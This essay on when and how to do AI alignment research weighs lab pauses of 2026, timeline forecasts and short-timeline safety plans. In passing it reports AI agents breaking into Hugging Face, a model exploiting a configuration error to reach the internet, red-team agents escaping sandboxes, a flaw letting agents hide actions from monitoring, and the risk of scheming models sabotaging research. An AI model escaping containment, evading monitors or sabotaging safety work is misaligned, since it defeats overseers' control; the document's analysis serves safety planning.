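Most of the criticism is about whose interests the model counts. One reader objected that people care about things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as their children's happiness and the survival of the world. Another pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. He makes the same complaint about a paper by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

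Bostrom replied to readers that he does not endorse this ethical view as the whole truth. He was examining one part of a more complicated question. His 2003 work found that if future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

The criticism is strongest against the advice to hurry. If a delay does little harm compared with the risk of losing the whole future, people have no reason to rush to AGI, and they should wait much longer before launching it. The criticism is weaker against the claim that a month of safety work achieves more once the real system exists, because that claim depends on how research works, not on whose lives count.

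### The safety cost of holding a model back

Leike acknowledged to Filan that holding back a model has a downside for safety if the model could have been doing alignment research. The size of that downside depends on what a pause stops. Researchers gain time with AI help if their company stops training the next model but keeps using the current one, but they go back to working at human speed if it also stops using the current one.

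In the worked example, 600 researchers complete 500 researcher-years of work a month with useful models and 50 without them, so they lose 450 researcher-years of work for each month they don't have the models. Researchers can do that work later, before models become dangerous, if every developer stops building more powerful AI at the same time, but they may never make up the lost time if rivals continue.

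Withholding a model can still be right, because a scheming model could sabotage the research or use its access to escape. Leike proposed getting much better at measuring alignment, so that companies would spend less time unsure whether a model was safe to use. OpenAI now puts Astra and similar models through an alignment evaluation that can block their use inside the company. The evaluation protects OpenAI's research, but an inconclusive result could delay alignment work that needs the model.

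### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

OpenAI's pauses began in July, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI immediately stopped all runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed each remaining project before deciding whether it could resume. The rule covered any run in which a model had these abilities, so it probably interrupted alignment experiments as well as capability research. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

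OpenAI also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra*, it used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying it was using smaller training runs and evaluations to "establish more evidence of alignment" before starting its largest planned reinforcement learning run. That run restarted on 28 August.

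Of OpenAI's pauses, this one came closest to the plan for using a slowdown well. The company held back a more powerful system while it studied smaller ones. Its researchers were also using Astra for alignment tasks that month, which is how they discovered that it was doing them badly. But the pause lasted only weeks, and OpenAI timed it in response to a security failure, not because it judged that AI had become useful enough to make the time valuable.

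Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, but it weakened that commitment in February. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI announced its pause days later. By the end of the month, Anthropic had also halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Those measures restricted particular kinds of testing and training, so they left more room for other research than a complete stop would have.

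OpenAI's September pause was broader. The company suspended training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore probably also stopped most alignment research that needed those models, although researchers could presumably still use weaker ones.

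One kind of safety work with AI did continue. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. Carlsmith suggests using AI for this sort of work, to improve safeguards and so enlarge the sweet spot.

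Even so, 11 days is very little time for research. In the worked example, 600 people would complete about 180 researcher-years of work in that time with useful models, but only about 18 without them. The pause may have done more for alignment by making later research safer than by giving researchers time.

The September pause is also slight evidence that stopping becomes easier with practice, since OpenAI paused more of its work than it had in August. But both pauses followed containment failures, which gave the company an immediate reason to act. A pause timed to help alignment research most might have to begin when nothing had gone wrong.

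### Calls for a longer slowdown and what has happened since October

In September, Amodei called for "an extra year or two", and the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" also called for a slowdown that year. In the worked example, an extra year is worth ten times as much after models become useful as before, provided that researchers can keep using them. A slowdown beginning in late 2026 would be closer to that higher value for work with a good measure of success than for conceptual research.

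The gain also depends on how many developers slow down. If one company waits a year while a rival keeps going, the rival may build a dangerous model on the original schedule. An industry-wide slowdown would avoid this, but only if it restricted training stronger models and let researchers keep using existing ones.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training at the start of the month, with internet access blocked. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported new weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra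 and Sol.

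## How urgent alignment work is when the pace of progress is unknown

People who choose an alignment project today do not know whether AI progress will slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate. In Leike's argument, urgency depends only on the time left before superintelligence. This is partly right, because an extra ten years would make putting off any task less harmful. But some tasks have to start now even if superintelligence is decades away.

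### Urgency and importance

The importance of a piece of work is how much it would help if finished in time, and its urgency is how much people lose by delaying it. A monitor for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet might be very important, but if it takes two months to write and nobody will need it for five years, people lose nothing by starting next year.

A task can be delayed by the time left minus the time it takes. If superintelligence is 26 years away, people have to start the 25-year theoretical research in Soares's example within a year. A three-month test of a model's honesty could wait 21 months even if superintelligence were only two years away. The theoretical research is therefore more urgent, although its deadline is much further off.

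Having less time can make some work less urgent. A long project becomes more urgent as the last date it could start and still finish in time approaches, but much less urgent once that date has passed. If superintelligence is two years away, nobody can finish a 25-year project before it arrives, so starting today is no better than starting next year unless partial results are useful.

Some alignment work is urgent because the opportunity to do it may disappear. Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, thinks it is lucky that models do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, and wants companies to keep it that way. If a company is about to adopt a design in which models reason in some other form, anyone who objects needs to do so before the company adopts it, whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2048.

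### Reasons to act early and reasons to act late

In 2014, the philosopher Toby Ord considered this problem for all work to reduce existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He wrote in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* that people are "nearsighted with respect to time". Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that they chose the wrong danger or the wrong way of dealing with it. Other people might have done the work anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier. So, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more when the danger is closer.

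Ord gives several reasons why some work is nevertheless worth more if people do it early:

- **Course setting.** If a field is working on the wrong problem, it wastes less effort the sooner it changes direction.
- **Self-improvement.** People who learn a skill early can use it for longer, and the same is true of an organisation that becomes more efficient.
- **Growth.** Early work can bring in money and people. Ord thinks an hour spent recruiting at the right time might produce a hundred hours of work later.
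- **Serial depth.** Research that has to go through many stages in order needs an early start.

As a rough guess, he thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years. He also accepted that people might need to do some technical research early to find out whether a risk was real, or to win academic respect for the field.

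Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and doing more of the specialist research afterwards. He based this on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade has now passed, and many forecasters expect such AI much sooner. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem for researchers who can experiment on models closer to the dangerous ones.

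The sooner superintelligence arrives, the less time there is for growth in the alignment field to pay off. The effective altruism community funds and staffs much of this work. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, puts the community's historical growth at 10% to 25% a year, at which rate it would double every three to seven years. Recruiting students could therefore matter a great deal if superintelligence arrives in 2040, but hardly at all if it arrives in 2027.

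### The case for waiting for AI labour

Nearsightedness is one reason to wait, but the prospect of faster AI labour may be a stronger one. Suppose a project would take a team two years, and AI that can do the same work ten times as fast arrives in a year. If the team waits for the AI, the project is finished after 14.4 months. If the team starts now and hands over the remaining half when the AI arrives, it is finished after 13.2 months. The year of human work brings the result forward by about five weeks.

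According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model recently told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people are not good at estimating their own productivity. But if the figures are even roughly right, an hour of a researcher's time could be worth much more next year than it is now.

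However, five weeks can matter. If the AI became dangerous two months after it became useful, only the team that had started early would finish in time.

A researcher who puts off a problem this year also won't have an extra year to spend on it when better models arrive. The argument for waiting is therefore a reason for researchers to choose work that AI will not soon do better, rather than to stop working.

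Money is different because a funder can save it. Forethought notes that once AI can do a job, an employer could hire as many AI workers as it could afford, all equally skilled, without having to recruit them. This is a reason to save some money for AI labour. But if superintelligence arrives soon, there may be little time to use such workers, and Forethought doubts that the field could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars at short notice. Forethought therefore suggests that people who can do useful research now should give more weight to the possibility that superintelligence arrives soon, while funders may have more influence if it arrives later.

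Researchers who leave alignment work for future AI to do are betting that such AI will arrive and that people will be able to trust it. If progress stalls before AI is useful for this research, they will have gained nothing by waiting. If the models turn out to be schemers, which pretend to be aligned while pursuing other goals, their research may be worse than none.

### Work that has to come before the AI labour

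Some alignment work is valuable mainly because it lets people use AI labour well, so they need to do much of it before that labour arrives. For example, the agents in Anthropic's August experiment could improve models because people had already built benchmarks for all ten failures.

Suppose 60 of the field's 600 researchers spend a year developing faster ways to check AI work, and as a result useful models make everyone six times as productive instead of five. If the window lasts a year, the field gains 600 researcher-years of work, ten times the 60 it spent. Ord's guess for early work on growth or direction is also tenfold. If the window lasts three months, the gain falls to 150 researcher-years, which is still more than the 60 spent.

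AI might eventually do this preparation more efficiently too, but METR found that models are still bad at some of it, including designing new evaluations. A more basic problem is that people who don't know whether a model is scheming can't find out by asking that model to design and run the test. They need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's honesty, such as results from tests that people have already tried on models with known flaws.

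Hobbhahn warns that some security measures a company will need when it automates its research could take years to develop. They may not seem necessary today, so they will be ready in time only if somebody plans far ahead.

People can also prepare questions for AI to work on. Hobbhahn suggests that researchers might write 100 project proposals for AI systems to carry out, instead of running many experiments themselves, though he had not thought this through in detail. A theoretical project that would take people decades to finish might also be worth starting, because a capable AI could use a written record of its main ideas and known dead ends to decide what to work on. Without that record, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which questions matter.

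Preparation can also be shortsighted. A benchmark designed around the flaws of today's models could be useless for later ones, and a proposal written in 2026 could rest on ideas that researchers have abandoned by 2028. General methods, such as planting errors to see whether reviewers notice them, are more likely to stay useful than tests for one model's faults.

### Choosing between a quick project and a slow one

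Suppose a team must choose between two projects. The quick one would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if superintelligence arrives early and by 1 point if it arrives late. The slow one would reduce the risk by 4 points if superintelligence arrives late, but would achieve nothing if it arrives early, because nobody could finish the project in time.

If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the expected reductions are:

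quick project: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

slow project: 0*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4(1 − *p*)

The quick project is better only if *p*, the chance of early arrival, is above 60%. At 50%, the slow project reduces the risk by 2 points on average and the quick one by 1.5. A team that thinks early arrival is slightly more likely than not should still choose the slow project. Planning only for the most likely date would be a mistake, because how much each project would achieve matters as much as how likely each date is.

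The example leaves out several things that could change the answer:

| Assumption | Quick project is better if early arrival is more likely than |
|---|---|
| As above | 60% |
| Even unfinished, the slow project reduces risk by 1 point under early arrival | 75% |
| Each point of risk reduction is worth 40% more under late arrival | 68% |
| The team can do the quick project first, then still get 2 points from the slow one under late arrival | 33% |

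The 75% figure applies if AI systems can make use of unfinished research. The 68% figure reflects Forethought's estimate that a future without an AI takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 instead of 2027. Forethought expects that a few people are more likely to end up with most of the power if full automation comes very early. The 30% to 50% estimate depends on several political judgements, and Forethought is not confident in it.

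The last row makes the most difference. The team has more reason to do the quick project first if delaying the slow one loses little. If the team could still get 3 of the slow project's 4 points after a delay, it should do the quick project first whatever the probability of early arrival. If it would get nothing, the threshold goes back to 60%. The team therefore needs to know how urgent the slow project is, as well as how important it is. Forethought makes the same point more generally, warning that people cannot always put off work for late-arrival scenarios without losing something.

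Real teams rarely have only two options, and the value of joining a project depends on how many others are working on similar ones. If hundreds of people were already working on quick projects, one more person might achieve more on a neglected slow one. Companies and governments could also make the early arrival of advanced AI less likely by slowing down.

### How far forecasts disagree

As of late 2026, detailed forecasts of AI timelines differ by more than 20 years. Some of the shortest come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gave median dates of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) for an "automated coder", which arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,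 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their minds in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

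The main reason was METR's investigation of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling of the overall pace of AI progress can imply a much larger speedup in researchers' work. AI improves through better methods and more computing power for training. If methods alone account for the doubling, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes computing power as well as labour, so under a simple economic model, researchers have to work about four to nine times as fast. New ideas also become harder to find, which might raise the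 figure to about ten. If the acceleration continues to compound, Cotra's extrapolation, which she calls naive, implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unpublished evidence.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the public version had several plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. The several methods they tried gave median or projected dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or other data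 from Anthropic, and several will be wrong together if that evidence is misleading.

thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause.

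The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and skilled forecasters expects a much longer wait. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Jason Lee, 2026) describes the panel's survey, which defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median forecast was 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

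Differences in definition do not explain the gap. Apart from the limit on cost, Lifland and colleagues' target, AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, is harder to reach than the panel's, yet they give it a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. Some of the disagreement may arise because the panel answered in April and May, long before METR's report. The AI Futures forecasts also leave out the chance of a deliberate slowdown.

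Forecasts that don't define their terms are even harder to compare. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, predicts "AGI 2027". Lee points out that it isn't clear how anyone could tell in a year's time whether this had come true.

Track records give some reason to put less weight on the slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, someone who correctly predicts the next 18 months could still be wrong about superintelligence, which may depend on abilities that are improving more slowly.

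This disagreement is large enough to change which project the hypothetical team should choose. Suppose "early arrival" means that AI better than top experts at virtually everything exists before 2028. If the chance of early arrival is 35%, the bottom of the AI Futures range, the slow project reduces the risk by 2.6 points and the quick one by 1.35. If it is 65%, the top of the range, the quick project is slightly better, with a reduction of 1.65 points compared with 1.4. But a one in five chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent early arrival would lower the 65% to 52%, and the slow project would be better again. For someone who gives early arrival a 5% chance, the slow project is much better.

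### A plan for short timelines

Hobbhahn published his call for a short-timeline plan in January 2025. He works at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies scheming in AI models. His median forecast was that AI would be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, but he thought that even a 10% chance of this justified having a plan. He wanted to have the best possible advice ready for a hypothetical company that fully expected to build such an AI by 2027 and was willing to listen to outsiders, but would not accept a delay of more than three months.

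He assumed that there would be no major breakthroughs in alignment and no major international treaty before then. Under those conditions, he thought developers had to, at a minimum, prevent their most capable models from being stolen or escaping, and make sure that the first AI to speed up alignment research significantly, perhaps tenfold, was not successfully scheming. They could then use this AI to do a century's worth of human safety research in less than a year, and apply the results to its successor.

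Hobbhahn's essential measures mostly build on existing methods. Developers would keep models' written reasoning readable and accurate, even if this doubled the cost of ordinary uses and raised the cost of high-stakes uses up to fivefold. They would monitor what models think and do, use control methods that work even if a model is scheming, and study how scheming develops. They would also need better evaluations and much stronger security. Hobbhahn still wanted some fundamental research, such as interpretability, but gave it a lower priority because relying on it would be too risky with so little time.

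He acknowledged the plan's weaknesses. It combines many safeguards without showing that they would fail in different circumstances, so one clever model might defeat several at once. It is also inconsistent, since a company that refuses to wait more than three months might not pay five times as much for readable reasoning. One reader noted that the plan assumes governments will not act in time, and suggested a different plan for short timelines, in which people show officials what dangerous models can do, explain the risks and prepare proposals for governments to use if they become more concerned.

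Others took up Hobbhahn's request for better plans, and a contest for AGI safety plans that linked to his post opened in July 2025. Events since then have supported some of his priorities. OpenAI relied partly on GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning to investigate why the model was doing badly on safety tasks. The break-ins of 2026 showed that companies could not always contain their models. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that companies were not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one and perhaps the model itself. If they are right, developers are not close to meeting either of Hobbhahn's minimum conditions.

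### Google DeepMind's "anytime" approach

In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan that does not depend on powerful AI arriving at a particular time. They were highly uncertain about timelines but found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030. They wanted an "anytime" approach, with safeguards the company could put in place quickly if needed, so they mainly chose methods that fit easily into how developers already train models. They acknowledged that more theoretical methods might offer stronger guarantees, but it was unclear whether those would be ready in time.

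The plan has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people supervise work that they cannot judge alone. In case that fails, they also treat the model as they would an employee who might be working against them, limiting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. Shah and colleagues said developers could adapt the approach to build an automated alignment researcher, though that was not their main aim. They expected that AI might have to do more of the safety work if AI progress became very fast.

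Some plans for aligning AI rely on it improving without large jumps, so that developers can test their safeguards on each new model and correct mistakes before the next. These plans assume that small increases in computing power and research effort will not suddenly produce a far more capable system. They do not assume any limit on how quickly those increases happen, which makes the assumption more plausible but means that small improvements could still come too fast for developers to test and correct each model. If ten small improvements arrive in three months instead of two years, developers have about nine days to test each one instead of about ten weeks.

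The plan is also limited to AI as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later research. An anytime approach makes it faster to apply existing safeguards, but does not by itself produce the missing ones. In 2026, Google DeepMind was also among the companies that backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express.

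thezvi proposes a useful test for plans like these. A plan is bad if it needs more time than people would have with superintelligence in 2027, and also bad if it assumes that date and has no fallback if superintelligence arrives later. He adds that he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

Hobbhahn's plan is designed for an early arrival of advanced AI, but much of it, including monitoring and security, would still be useful if AI arrived later. Its main drawback in that case is that people would have neglected fundamental research. Google DeepMind's plan is easier to adapt to different dates, though it too favours methods that are ready soon. If every group favoured such methods, the field would be poorly prepared for a late arrival. It can avoid this if some researchers start slow projects now while others work on safeguards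 that could be ready by 2027.
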